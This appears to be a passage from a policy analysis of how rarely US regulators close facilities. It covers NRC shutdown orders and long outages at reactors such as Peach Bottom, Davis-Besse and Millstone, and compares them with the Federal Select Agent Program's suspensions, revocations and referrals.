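NRC officials estimated the yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants' design limit at roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 at each site. They acted anyway because a single earthquake could both break a reactor's cooling-water pipes and disable the emergency system meant to replace that water. NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* shows that the order for Maine Yankee ended on 24 May, after the owner found the error in only 19 pipe lines, far fewer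 than the NRC had first thought. The orders for Beaver Valley and FitzPatrick ended in August. The NRC let Surry 1 run again on 22 August, but Surry 2 stayed shut for repairs.

The NRC later found the same method in calculations for more than a dozen other plants but didn't order any of them to shut. At many of these plants, the method affected only a few systems. Salem 1 in New Jersey had an extensive problem but received an "immediate action letter" instead of an order, and the owner of the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina shut them voluntarily.

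The accident at Three Mile Island came two weeks after the orders. The NRC at first let some reactors of the same make, Babcock and Wilcox, keep running while their owners made changes, but all of them later shut temporarily. In its answers to Hart, the NRC attributed those shutdowns to its staff's recommendations, so a strict count of orders excludes them. Including them would raise the number of closures over design.

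Among the known cases, Peach Bottom is the only plant that the NRC ordered to shut because of how its operators and managers behaved.

### How rare these orders are

The identified orders since the NRC began work in 1975 can be set against the number of reactor-years, where one reactor licensed for one year counts as one. GAO gives 76 licensed reactors in 1983 and 107 in 1987, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) gives 103 in 2006. Nuclear Engineering International counted 95 for 2025. Taking the midpoint between successive counts, and assuming an average of 65 before 1983, gives this estimate:

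- 1975 to 1982: 8 years × 65 = 520
- 1983 to 1986: 4 years × 91.5 = 366
- 1987 to 2005: 19 years × 105 = 1,995
- 2006 to 2025: 20 years × 99 = 1,980

The total is about 4,860 reactor-years. If the assumed early average is wrong by 10 reactors, the total changes by less than 2%.

| Reason for the order | Orders | Reactors covered | Reactor-years per reactor covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 1 | 2 | 2,430 |
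| Design | 5 | 5 | 970 |
| Both | 6 | 7 | 690 |

These are minimum counts, so the true rates may be higher. The NRC issued all six orders in two decisions, on two days eight years apart, so the rates make the orders look more regular than they were. In its 1987 report, GAO counted five operating plants shut by order in the previous 25 years, which matches the four sites of 1979 plus Peach Bottom if each site counts once.

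Long closures are much more common than shutdown orders. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, a critical report on long outages, counts 38 reactors that shut for at least a year in the 27 years after Three Mile Island. Few of these closures can have resulted from the orders in the table, since four of the five reactors closed in 1979 were allowed to restart within six months. Owners usually shut a troubled plant before the NRC orders them to, as the later cases of Davis-Besse and Millstone also show.

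An NRC official told GAO that when the agency finds a serious violation, it first tries to settle the matter with the owner. If the owner refuses to act, the NRC can demand that it show why the plant should not close, and some owners have shut their plants at that stage. But GAO examined five plants with long records of safety problems and found that the NRC had not made this demand of any of them. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, for example, the NRC criticised the management for years, but the owner, not the NRC, shut the plant in April 1986.

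GAO's main complaint was that the NRC had no guidelines on when it would close a plant. In May 1986 Congress asked the five commissioners to define an "undue risk" to the public, but they could not agree. GAO recommended guidelines so that owners would know which problems could lead to a shutdown. GAO records that the NRC declined to publish them because it believed it already had a formal process for these decisions. The NRC's research director had argued that each plant's design, staff and licence were too different for a "cookbook". That is a fair point about the final decision, but the NRC could still have warned owners that widespread sleeping in a control room could close a plant.

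### The sleeping guards of 2007

Twenty years after the order, staff at Peach Bottom were again sleeping on duty. This time they were armed guards employed by a contractor, and they slept in the "ready room", where they waited to respond to intruders. Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the NRC, describes the sequence of events.

The NRC received a tip on 27 March 2007 that guards at Peach Bottom routinely slept on duty and that managers knew. On 30 April it wrote to the plant's owner, Exelon, about the tip, and Exelon replied a month later that the guards were attentive. In June a guard told security managers that he had filmed colleagues sleeping on duty, and they later told him to stop filming. NRC inspectors checked on 22 August and found the guards awake. On 10 September a New York television station broadcast the videos, including one from 10 August. A week later the guard who had reported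 the problem was suspended over "trustworthiness concerns".

In February 2008 the NRC issued a white finding, its second-lowest grade of severity. It did not order either reactor to reduce power, and Lochbaum reports that it fined neither Exelon nor the guards. NRC investigators concluded that the plant's security had protected the public adequately throughout, although the sleeping guards had weakened one layer of it.

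Lochbaum argues that the two cases were essentially the same, because staff slept regularly and managers tolerated it in both, so the NRC was either too harsh in 1987 or too lenient in 2007. His comparison is strong regarding the managers, but it does not show that the NRC should have closed the plant in 2007. Operators control the reactor directly, and a sleeping crew can let a minor fault become an accident. Sleeping guards matter only if someone attacks, and other parts of the security system still work. An owner can also replace guards while the reactor runs. In 1987 the NRC doubted both the operators and their managers, and stopping the reactor was the surest way to remove the danger while the company replaced or retrained them.

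The NRC's handling of the 2007 tip is much harder to defend. In 1987 it had inspectors watching the control room around the clock within three days, but in 2007 it waited more than a month and then wrote to the company whose managers the tip accused. The NRC could have sent inspectors to the ready room at night without shutting anything down.

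## Davis-Besse and Millstone: an order withheld, and plants kept shut without one

In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year, but then let the reactor run for nearly seven weeks past that date. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Davis-Besse then stayed closed for two years without a shutdown order, as reactors at Millstone in Connecticut had in the 1990s.

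### Suspected cracks in the lid

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran Davis-Besse, an 882-megawatt nuclear plant on Lake Erie about 20 miles east of Toledo. The reactor's fuel sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid is carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining underneath, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. Most of them guide the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks.

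A crack along the length of a nozzle usually leaks long before it becomes dangerous, so operators have time to find it. A crack around the circumference can sever the nozzle, and the pressure in the vessel could then shoot it out of the lid. Cooling water would escape through the hole, and the fuel would probably melt if the backup systems failed.

Operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found circumferential cracks at two reactors in February and April 2001. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 American reactors of this general type. The NRC asked owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November the owners of ten had done the inspection or agreed to shut down in time, and the NRC had given D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan 19 extra days because the reactor had already been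 shut for part of the autumn. That left Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy wanted to wait until 30 March 2002, when it planned to refuel.

The evidence against waiting was indirect but strong. Davis-Besse was one of seven operating reactors made by Babcock and Wilcox. Inspections had found cracked nozzles at all of the other six, and circumferential cracks at three of them. FirstEnergy relied on its inspections during earlier refuellings, but its photographs were too poor to persuade NRC staff. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. The plant's licence allowed no leakage from this part of the reactor, but nobody could confirm a leak without stopping the reactor to look.

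### The draft order and the compromise

The NRC's inspector general reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 16 November the director of the NRC office that oversees reactors sent a draft shutdown order to the agency's executive director and wrote that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run beyond 31 December without the inspections. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection. On 21 November the executive director passed the draft to the commissioners and told them staff intended to issue it after at least five working days.

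About six days later, a senior NRC manager called the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him about the order, and asked what the company could do to persuade the NRC not to issue it. That afternoon, the company offered to shut the plant by 16 February and inspect every nozzle. Until then, it would lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605°F to 598°F to slow any cracking, limit maintenance on backup safety systems so that they stayed available, and assign an operator to respond to an accident. The shutdown date was 47 days later than the NRC had wanted and 42 days earlier than the company had wanted.

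On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose the order over the offer. For the second, the manager running the meeting asked whether anyone thought the plant would lose a nozzle or have another serious safety event before 16 February, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The next day the director spoke to the three dissenters, who did not feel strongly enough to file a formal disagreement, and he dropped the order.

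Changing the question made agreement much easier. The NRC can order a shutdown when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, whether or not its staff expect an accident. But serious reactor accidents are so rare that one is unlikely in any given seven weeks, even at a badly run plant.

The company's offer was also weaker than it looked. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", since running the reactor slightly cooler would do little to slow cracks over seven weeks. Staff gave more weight to the promised operator, but later learned that FirstEnergy intended to give the job to someone with other duties. NRC staff kept no record of who attended the meeting, how each person voted or how they had analysed the offer. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until December 2002, a year later.

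NRC staff had a practical argument for delay. The inspection needed specialised equipment, and one engineer believed that the country had only two suitable sets, so a plant that stopped on 31 December might have waited weeks. But that argument concerns cost rather than safety, because a reactor that is shut down is in little danger of losing a nozzle.

### How large the known risk was

GAO reviewed the NRC's estimate of the risk of letting Davis-Besse run in 2004. NRC staff put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a loss of cooling water at one in 50 per year. They used FirstEnergy's figure of about one in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the fuel. Together, these figures imply an added risk of fuel damage of about one in 18,500 per year. The plant's estimated yearly risk had previously been between one in 25,000 and one in 15,150, so the suspected cracks roughly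 doubled it.

The yearly increase in risk was over five times the limit in the NRC's guidance on licence changes, under which the agency would generally refuse a change that added more than one in 100,000 per year. For the period from 31 December to 16 February, the NRC calculated an added risk of one in 200,000. Scaling the yearly figure to those 47 days gives a higher risk of about one in 144,000. Even the NRC's lower figure was ten times the limit in its guidance on relaxing a plant's operating requirements.

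NRC officials told GAO that they found the risk acceptable because it would last only seven weeks and the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed using the figure of one in 200,000, although it appears in the written reasons they sent to FirstEnergy. GAO's consultants, three professors of engineering, thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion, and so uncertain that its value was questionable.

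The NRC still had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so its staff used the guidance on licence changes, which lists five safety principles. They told the commissioners' assistants that Davis-Besse did not explicitly meet four of the five but could run safely until February. GAO repeated its 1987 recommendation for guidance on shutdowns, and the NRC again declined.

### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. The inspection found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one was circumferential, and it did not go all the way through the nozzle wall. NRC staff had therefore been fairly accurate about the danger they were considering.

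They had not considered the danger that workers found in early March. Boric acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had dissolved the steel beside it and left a cavity the size of a pineapple. At that spot, only the stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the lid could have lasted two to 13 months after 16 February, though it warned that the estimate was very uncertain. At the low end, the lid would have failed only two or three weeks after 30 March, the company's preferred date.

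The corrosion had continued for at least four years, with plenty of signs. Workers had seldom cleaned the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late that year and May 2001. Acid and rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. A FirstEnergy official said he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000, but the inspector did not remember seeing them. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected the plant less.

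The NRC's regional administrator later said in an NRC news release that the agency would have acted immediately to shut the plant "had the NRC known" about the leakage. He was probably right, because the licence prohibited any such leak. But NRC inspectors had seen several of the signs without recognising what they meant, so the agency's power to close the plant was of little use.

### Did the owner's finances decide it?

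The inspector general concluded that the NRC had delayed the shutdown "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. FirstEnergy had told the NRC about that cost and about the possible effect on the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio. A senior official acknowledged that staff had considered how much the company would lose, particularly if an inspection found no cracks. One of the NRC's formal goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees, and the director said it was right to consider costs as long as the plant remained safe. Deregulation had also shifted more of the cost of shutdowns to shareholders.

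The inspector general also found that staff seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before they would close a plant. One official admitted that the agency disliked litigation and wanted to be sure of winning. At Davis-Besse the fear of litigation was unfounded. The company's president said he had told the director, shortly before the draft went to the commissioners, that the plant would shut voluntarily by 31 December if NRC staff remained unconvinced. A phone call would have been enough to shut it. The director confirmed that the company had offered to do so without an order.

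The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003), he accepted only that staff should have documented their decision sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering. He argued that the agency considers costs only after it is satisfied about safety, and that the August bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date. He said staff had correctly judged the risk of losing a nozzle to be "acceptably small", and that it was unfair to blame them for corrosion they did not know about. He had no doubt that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify its date.

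Meserve's point about hindsight is fair, because the cavity does not show that the staff misjudged the cracks. But he relied heavily on the unanimous vote and did not mention the three people who had just voted for the order. He also did not explain why the agency should accept a risk above the limits in its own guidance.

GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to confirm or refute the claim about money. The interviews show that staff considered the cost, but not that they would have tolerated a danger they believed to be serious. The staff probably saw the case as uncertain and let cost influence how they used their discretion. This criticism is milder than the inspector general's, but it still matters because a regulator deciding whether to order a licensee to stop will often be uncertain.

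The draft order was enough to produce a compromise. FirstEnergy had insisted throughout the autumn on running until 30 March, but agreed to shut down six weeks earlier within a day or so of hearing that the order had reached the commissioners. The evidence from the company's president suggests that the NRC could have got the full shutdown by insisting on it.

### The penalties

NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) announced the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed. The maximum was then about $120,000 per violation per day, so the fine equalled roughly 45 days of one violation at that rate. FirstEnergy paid it in September 2005. The NRC also issued orders against four people, including three former managers, for deliberately giving it inaccurate and incomplete information about the cleaning and inspection of the reactor lid. According to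 Fox News' *Record Fine Mulled for Ohio Nuke Plant*, the agency banned Andrew Siemaszko, a former company engineer, from the industry for five years.

On 20 January 2006 the Justice Department announced that FirstEnergy's nuclear company would pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, on top of the NRC's smaller fine, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). A grand jury had also indicted three former employees for making false statements. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* adds that the company could not pass the cost on to its customers. The company also had to admit that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past 31 December 2001.

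That admission partly excuses the NRC staff, because the company was giving them false information during negotiations. It also shows the risk of relying on a licensee's account of its own plant in a doubtful case. The staff had independent evidence from six similar reactors, all of which had cracks, but FirstEnergy's assurances helped persuade them that Davis-Besse could wait.

As at Peach Bottom, the closure cost far more than the penalties. GAO put the cost of the outage at about $640 million by March 2004, when the NRC approved the restart. FirstEnergy spent $348 million of this on replacement electricity and $293 million on operations, maintenance and equipment, including $47 million for a new lid. A routine refuelling outage would have cost about $60 million. The outage lasted roughly 25 months and cost about $840,000 a day, so the NRC's record fine equalled the cost of six or seven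 days of closure. The NRC and Justice Department penalties totalled about 5% of the cost of the outage.

### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast. It shut Unit 1 in November 1995 to refuel. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, had complained that it was moving all the hot fuel from Unit 1 into the storage pool at each refuelling, sooner than the licence allowed. Further checks found other places where the plant did not match the documents on which the NRC had licensed it. The company shut Unit 2 in February 1996 and Unit 3 at the end of March because of doubts about their safety equipment. *Time* magazine had put Galatis on its cover earlier in March, which added to the pressure on the company and the NRC.

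The NRC controlled when the three units could reopen, although it had not ordered any of them to shut. In June 1996 it decided that no unit could restart without a vote of the commissioners. In August it ordered Northeast Utilities to have an independent team verify that the company had corrected each unit's design and licensing problems. In October it ordered the company to have an outside organisation oversee its treatment of employees who raised safety concerns. The company therefore also had to satisfy outsiders that its staff could report problems without retaliation.

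In 1997 the NRC fined Millstone's operators $2.1 million, which Fox News reports was its largest fine until Davis-Besse. All three units had already been shut for well over a year. The commissioners approved the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998, more than two years after it shut down, and of Unit 2 in April 1999, after more than three years.

Northeast Utilities announced in July 1998 that Unit 1 would stay shut permanently. The NRC had not revoked the reactor's licence, and the owner's reasons were largely economic. Unit 1 was the oldest and smallest of the three, and Connecticut was about to open its electricity market to competition. The expense of meeting the NRC's conditions probably made the decision easier, but it is hard to say whether the reactor would have reopened under a more lenient regulator.

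### How control over restart works

The NRC controlled the restart of Davis-Besse through a confirmatory action letter, which it sent on 13 March 2002, within days of learning about the cavity. One of the actions listed in the letter was to obtain NRC approval before restarting, as the agency later reminded the company (NRC, 2002). In April the NRC set up a special oversight panel, which drew up a restart checklist. FirstEnergy had to replace the reactor lid, correct the programs that had allowed the corrosion, and show that it was ready to run the plant. It also replaced the plant's management.

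The panel looked beyond the damaged equipment and asked FirstEnergy to assess its safety culture, meaning whether the organisation gave safety problems the attention they deserved. In February 2004 the NRC still doubted that the improvements would last, which was one reason for the delay. When it approved the restart in March, it required annual independent assessments of safety culture for five years. The panel continued until May 2005, when the NRC moved the plant to an expanded version of normal oversight (NRC 2005).

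The legal instruments differed at the two plants, but in both cases the NRC gained most of its power after the owner had shut down. While a reactor is running, the NRC has to justify closing it, and its staff may worry about whether their evidence would survive a challenge. Once the reactor is shut and the NRC controls the restart, the owner has to show that the plant is ready. Delay also begins to hurt the owner instead of helping it. In late 2001, each extra week of discussion let FirstEnergy sell another week of electricity, but in 2003, with the plant shut, each extra week cost the company nearly $6 million. The NRC could ask for more information, or remain unconvinced, without taking new enforcement action.

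The NRC has regular opportunities to use this power because reactors have to stop to refuel. Davis-Besse stopped every two years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns*, the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska stopped in April 2011 for a refuelling that should have taken six to eight weeks, but it stayed shut for about two and a half years as workers found dozens of safety problems. Some of the problems dated from the plant's construction in the late 1960s.

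Control over restart cannot stop a dangerous plant that is already running. Davis-Besse refuelled in 1998 and 2000 while its lid was probably corroding, and restarted both times because the NRC had not recognised the problem. Control over restart is most useful after something has exposed a failure. Before that, the regulator needs good inspections and a willingness to order a shutdown on incomplete evidence.

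### What the long outages show

*Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, which David Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2006, counts 51 outages of a year or more at 41 reactors. Wald (2006), in *Reactors Prone to Long Closings, Study Finds*, gives Lochbaum's breakdown of the causes:

| Main reason for the outage | Outages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an adequate level of safety | 36 | 71% |
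| Replacing major components | 11 | 22% |
| Recovering from damage | 4 | 8% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The 36 safety outages involved flaws in equipment, procedures or training. By comparison, the known shutdown orders covered only seven reactors, including the two at Peach Bottom.

The NRC almost never orders a plant to close, but it is not rare for an owner to lose a year or more of operation over safety. An owner that looked only at the number of orders would therefore badly underestimate how much it could lose from a serious safety failure.

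However, the 36 outages are not all examples of strict regulation. Lochbaum's categories describe why each plant was shut, but not how often the NRC controlled the restart. He also regards the outages as evidence of weak regulation, because he believes the NRC tolerated problems until they were too serious to ignore. Davis-Besse supports his view, since the owner might have needed only a much shorter repair if the NRC had acted on the signs of leakage in 1999 or 2000.

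Another objection is that the closures were not sanctions, because the owners stopped the plants for their own reasons. Some of the closures did begin that way. Davis-Besse and Millstone 1 both stopped to refuel, and once the cavity was found at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy would have had to replace the lid before running the plant again, even without a regulator.

But the objection does not explain why the plants stayed shut for so long. Davis-Besse's refuelling outage in 2000 lasted 42 days, and the one that began in 2002 lasted about 25 months. Some of the extra time went to repairs that the owner would have had to do anyway, and some went to satisfying the NRC about matters such as safety culture. A company losing $840,000 a day is unlikely to have chosen to study such matters at that length on its own. Millstone's owner is also unlikely to have chosen the outside oversight that the NRC imposed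 by order.

A regulator can influence even a voluntary shutdown. FirstEnergy agreed to the February date to avoid an order, and its president was prepared to shut down even earlier if the NRC insisted. An owner that expects an order may prefer to shut down first, since a formal order would damage its reputation and perhaps its credit rating.

The best way to separate the NRC's part in an outage from the owner's would be to compare when the owner considered the plant ready with when the NRC let it restart. A long gap would show that the NRC had kept the plant closed, while a short one would suggest that repairs or the owner's caution accounted for most of the outage. Lochbaum's totals do not separate the two, so the 36 safety outages are an upper limit on how many year-long safety closures the NRC prolonged up to 2006.

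## How often the select-agent program suspends, revokes or refers

From 2018 to 2024, FSAP imposed three new full suspensions and reported one revocation. FSAP generally has to suspend an entity's registration to stop its laboratory work, whereas the NRC often gains control over a reactor's restart when the reactor is already shut down, for example to refuel. Entities must renew their registration at least every three years, and FSAP inspects their laboratories and records first, but renewal doesn't require the laboratories to stop work.

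The table uses the program's annual reports, which cover 2015 onward. Entity counts are from the end of each year, and referrals are for possible fines. A dash means the program gave no separate figure.

| Year | Registered entities | Inspections | New suspensions | Revocations | New corrective action plans | Entities referred | Matters sent to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 216 | 3, type not given | – | 6 | 4 | 16 |
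| 2016 | 276 | 181 | 3, type not given | – | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 2017 | 263 | 169 | 2, type not given | – | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| 2018 | 253 | 206 | 5 partial | – | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2019 | 247 | 189 | 1 full | – | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2020 | 244 | 149 | 0 | – | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| 2021 | 233 | 206 | 2 full | – | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 2022 | 234 | 197 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 2023 | 226 | 197 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

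The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the program's health side, had listed no annual report for 2025 in *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* as of 21 July 2026. The 2024 report came out in September 2025, so the next one was not yet late. According to a separate summary of how quickly inspectors finish their paperwork (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026), the program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 and made two "immediate action observations", the kind of finding that can come with a partial suspension. A 43-day lapse in government funding limited its work that autumn.

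The FBI column mostly reflects bookkeeping, because FSAP notifies the FBI of every reported loss and of any security problem, however small. Nine of the 14 matters in 2024 concerned losses. The laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as vials that staff had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. Another of the 14 matters was a suspected phishing email. The FBI considered none of the 24 matters in 2022 for criminal investigation, according to FSAP, but it considered seven of the 16 in 2023.

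### The yearly chance of a full suspension

The yearly counts for 2018 to 2024 add up to 1,667 entity-years, counted in the same way as reactor-years. There were three full suspensions in that time, a rate of 0.18% a year, or about one in 560. At that rate, a laboratory that stays registered for ten years has a 1.8% chance of a full suspension. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate is wide, from about one in 2,700 to one in 190.

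The figures for 2015 to 2017 are harder to use because FSAP did not separate full from partial suspensions. At least one of the eight suspensions was full. It followed the Defense Department's acknowledgment in May 2015 that one of its laboratories, in Utah, had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake. According to the U.S. Army's *Dugway Proving Ground Anthrax Shipment AR 15 6*, CDC inspected the laboratory again on 27 and 28 August, suspended its registration for anthrax on the second day, and extended the suspension to all select agents three days later. The Army's investigators called the shipments a serious breach of the rules but concluded they had posed no risk to public health.

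The other two suspensions of 2015 were at academic institutions. According to the Federal Select Agent Program (2016), one had let an agent escape containment and infect laboratory animals, and the other had failed to secure its agents, account for its stock and train its staff. Either failure could have justified a full suspension. The two suspensions of 2017, however, may have been partial. Both were still in force at the end of that year, but the program's figures for 2018 show no entity under full suspension.

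If Dugway was the only full suspension in those three years, the total for the decade is four in 2,497 entity-years, or about one per 620 entity-years. If all eight were full, the total is 11, or about one per 230. Including partial suspensions, the total is 16, or about one per 156. The NRC's known shutdown orders covered one reactor for every 690 reactor-years. That is close to the lowest FSAP rate, but the NRC's orders all date from 1979 and 1987, whereas FSAP last fully suspended a laboratory in 2021.

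FSAP evidently does not exempt the government's own laboratories from full suspension, its strongest ordinary sanction. Two of the four suspensions known to be full were at Army laboratories, Dugway in 2015 and the Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in 2019. Federal laboratories make up only 13% to 16% of registered entities, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and federal laboratories do a large share of the most dangerous work. Five of the eight entities approved for the highest level of containment in 2024 were federal.

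### Why enforcement fell after 2018

FSAP imposed 13 suspensions from 2015 to 2018 and only three in the next six years. New corrective action plans fell from 13 to five, and referrals from 18 to four. The number of laboratories also fell, but far too little to explain these declines. Suspensions of any kind dropped from 1.2% of entity-years to 0.2%.

FSAP also inspected almost as often, averaging 193 inspections a year in the first period and 189 in the second. During the pandemic, however, it did many of them remotely. In 2020 inspectors carried out 43 of their 149 inspections on site, 103 remotely and three as a mixture of the two. In 2021 only 19 of 206 were fully on site. Inspectors on a video call can check inventory records, but they are more likely to miss a door propped open. Remote inspection may therefore have lowered the numbers for 2020 and 2021, although the decline had begun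 in 2019 and continued after the worst of the pandemic.

FSAP may also have been unusually strict in the first period. The Dugway shipments led to a congressional hearing in July 2015, and three government reviews of laboratory oversight came out that October. Such scrutiny gives a regulator good reason to suspend in doubtful cases.

Another possibility is that the weakest laboratories left the program. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew their registrations, usually telling FSAP that they no longer needed select agents. One laboratory, however, withdrew in 2017 while suspended. A federal laboratory withdrew the same year after inspectors confirmed a complaint about its biosafety, and one of the two laboratories suspended in 2021 withdrew rather than return. None of the three withdrawals was counted as a revocation, so counting only revocations understates how often enforcement ends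 a laboratory's work with select agents.

The only reported revocation came in 2023, when the Federal Select Agent Program revoked a commercial entity's registration for failing to comply with the rules. The program recorded no suspensions in 2022 or 2023, so it seems to have revoked the registration without suspending it first.

FSAP cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. This argument has the same weakness as the NRC's argument about its notices without fines, because FSAP decides what counts as a problem. The record on actual harm is better evidence. FSAP says work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among their workers since 2003 and no reported illness among the general public. However, a serious outbreak from a laboratory would be rare even under weak regulation, so twenty years without one do not rule out a substantial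 risk. Minor incidents are common. Laboratories reported 215 releases in 2023, a category that includes any exposure of a worker, and one of them made somebody ill. Many such reports come from hospital and diagnostic laboratories that are not registered.

CDC's 2015 internal review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, described the agency's enforcement options as limited and hard to match to the range of problems that inspectors found. CDC resolved most violations through negotiated plans. A plan typically takes six to nine months, but one entity that began a plan in 2020 was still on it at the start of 2024. Because FSAP cannot impose a fine itself, it has few options between a negotiated plan and an order to stop work.

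FSAP learns of problems from confidential complaints as well as inspections. In 2016 it received two complaints about laboratories, and CDC reported that one led to a referral and to one of that year's three suspensions. The Peach Bottom shutdown also began with a tip.

### Two suspension letters from 2021

Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain two of FSAP's suspension letters. FSAP blacked out the names of the laboratories.

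The first followed an inspection from 19 to 22 January 2021. Edwin and Taniewski, who directed the health and agriculture sides of the program, suspended the laboratory's registration on 19 February. *Suspension of Registration* (Edwin and Taniewski, 2021) cites seven sections of the rules, on registration, the official responsible for compliance, security, biosafety, incident response, training and records. FSAP's inspection report, sent to the laboratory on 1 February, had listed the corrections the laboratory would have to make before FSAP considered restoring the registration.

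The laboratory could continue its diagnostic work if it qualified for an exemption. A laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's or animal's sample may identify it without being registered, provided it reports the agent and then destroys it or sends it to a registered laboratory. FSAP could therefore stop the planned work with select agents without cutting off test results to the doctors or vets who relied on them.

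The second letter, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), took effect the day it was dated, 11 March. The laboratory had reported discrepancies in its inventory in January 2019, October and November 2020, and January 2021. After each incident, its responsible official had assured FSAP in writing that staff had been retrained. FSAP concluded that the laboratory's failure to keep track of its vials was systemic.

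The letter required the laboratory to:

- stop all work with select agents at once, except for counting the vials
- confirm by 18 March that it had stopped and that its stocks were secure
- count every vial of every select agent
- rewrite its inventory procedures and train all approved staff in them
- have the responsible official take a larger part in checking the inventory

The laboratory had until 11 August, five months after the letter, to finish. If it failed, FSAP could revoke its registration, and it would have to destroy its select agents or transfer them to another registered entity. The laboratory could appeal within 30 days, but all work had to remain stopped during the appeal. Similarly, a reactor owner must comply with an immediately effective NRC order while contesting it.

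The letters almost certainly concern two different laboratories, because the grounds are different and the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) had no reason to suspend a registration in March that it had already suspended in February. The letters also match the two full suspensions in FSAP's report for 2021. In that report, one entity was suspended for multiple failures to comply and then withdrew. The other was suspended for repeated inventory discrepancies, corrected its problems and got its registration back the same year. If the match is right, the second suspension lasted less than ten months.

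Two details in the letters do not fit FSAP's published policy, which reserves full suspension for an "imminent danger" to health or to the security of the agents. First, in March FSAP relied on a broader power to suspend any entity that does not meet the requirements of its regulations. Second, the laboratory had reported discrepancies for two years before FSAP acted, and four weeks passed between the end of the January inspection and the first suspension. Missing vials could mean that someone has stolen a pathogen, so a danger to security was at least arguable, but neither delay suggests that FSAP expected disaster within days. In practice it seems to use suspension against persistent disorder as well as immediate danger.

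FSAP's policy is to refer every full suspension to an outside body, yet it referred no entity to the health department's inspector general or the agriculture department's investigators in 2021 or 2022. It may have referred the two suspensions to the FBI or, if the laboratories were federal, to another department's inspector general. If it did not, it failed to follow its own policy.

### Where referrals lead

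A referral can start an investigation, but few are known to end in a fine. The known select-agent settlements of the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) since the Texas A&M case are:

| Year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $165,000 |
| 2017 | $250,000 |
| 2017 | $55,000 |
| 2018 | $100,000 |
| 2022 | $30,000 |

HHS OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022) announced the most recent settlement, dated 9 December 2022. The laboratory had allegedly given two people access to select agents without a current security risk assessment, the FBI records check that everyone who handles the agents must pass. FSAP referred nobody to HHS OIG in 2021 or 2022, so any referral that led to the settlement must have come in 2020 or earlier, at least about two years before the case was settled.

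The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) referred 22 entities from 2015 to 2024, and HHS OIG reached four known settlements in that period, which suggests roughly one referral in five ends in a fine. The true share could be higher, because the agriculture side's investigators can also seek penalties, the list of settlements may be incomplete, and the latest cases may still be open. It could also be lower, because the 2017 settlements may have arisen from referrals before 2015. As a rough check, ten of the 14 referrals from 2015 to 2017 had closed by the time of FSAP's report for 2017, and HHS OIG reached only two known settlements in 2017 and one in 2018.

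On these figures, a registered laboratory is about as likely to pay a fine to HHS OIG in a given year as to be fully suspended. At the NRC, fines are routine and suspensions are very rare. The difference arises largely because Congress divided the work so that FSAP has to persuade another office, which has many other duties, to take up a case.

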